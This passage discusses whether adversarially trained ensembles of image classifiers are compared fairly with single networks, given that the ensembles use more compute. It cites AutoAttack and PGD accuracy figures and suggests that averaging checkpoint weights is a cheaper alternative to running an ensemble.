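Most comparisons give the ensemble more compute than the single network. A three-member ensemble takes three times as much compute to run, and it also takes more to train. With ten-step attacks, Bui and colleagues' method needs about 14 passes through each of three members per batch. That is about 42 in total, or 3.5 times the roughly 12 needed for ordinary adversarial training on clean and attacked images. With this extra compute, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 25.1% to 31.9%. The gain can be much smaller with other methods, as with Wang and Wang's ensemble of five TRADES models, which beat a single one by only a point.

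A fair comparison would test the ensemble against one larger network that uses as much compute. Bui and colleagues kept the number and size of the members equal across ensemble methods, but their single network was no larger than one member. Mądry and colleagues' results show only that size can bring other benefits. Making the layers ten times as wide, which takes roughly a hundred times as much compute per image, raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.7% to 45.8% and raised clean accuracy more, from 79.4% to 87.3%.

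An ensemble of saved checkpoints needs no further training, but running it takes more compute than running a single model. Averaging the checkpoints' weights avoids this extra compute because it produces one model. A developer can therefore start with the weight average and use the ensemble only if it does clearly better under an attack on its combined output.
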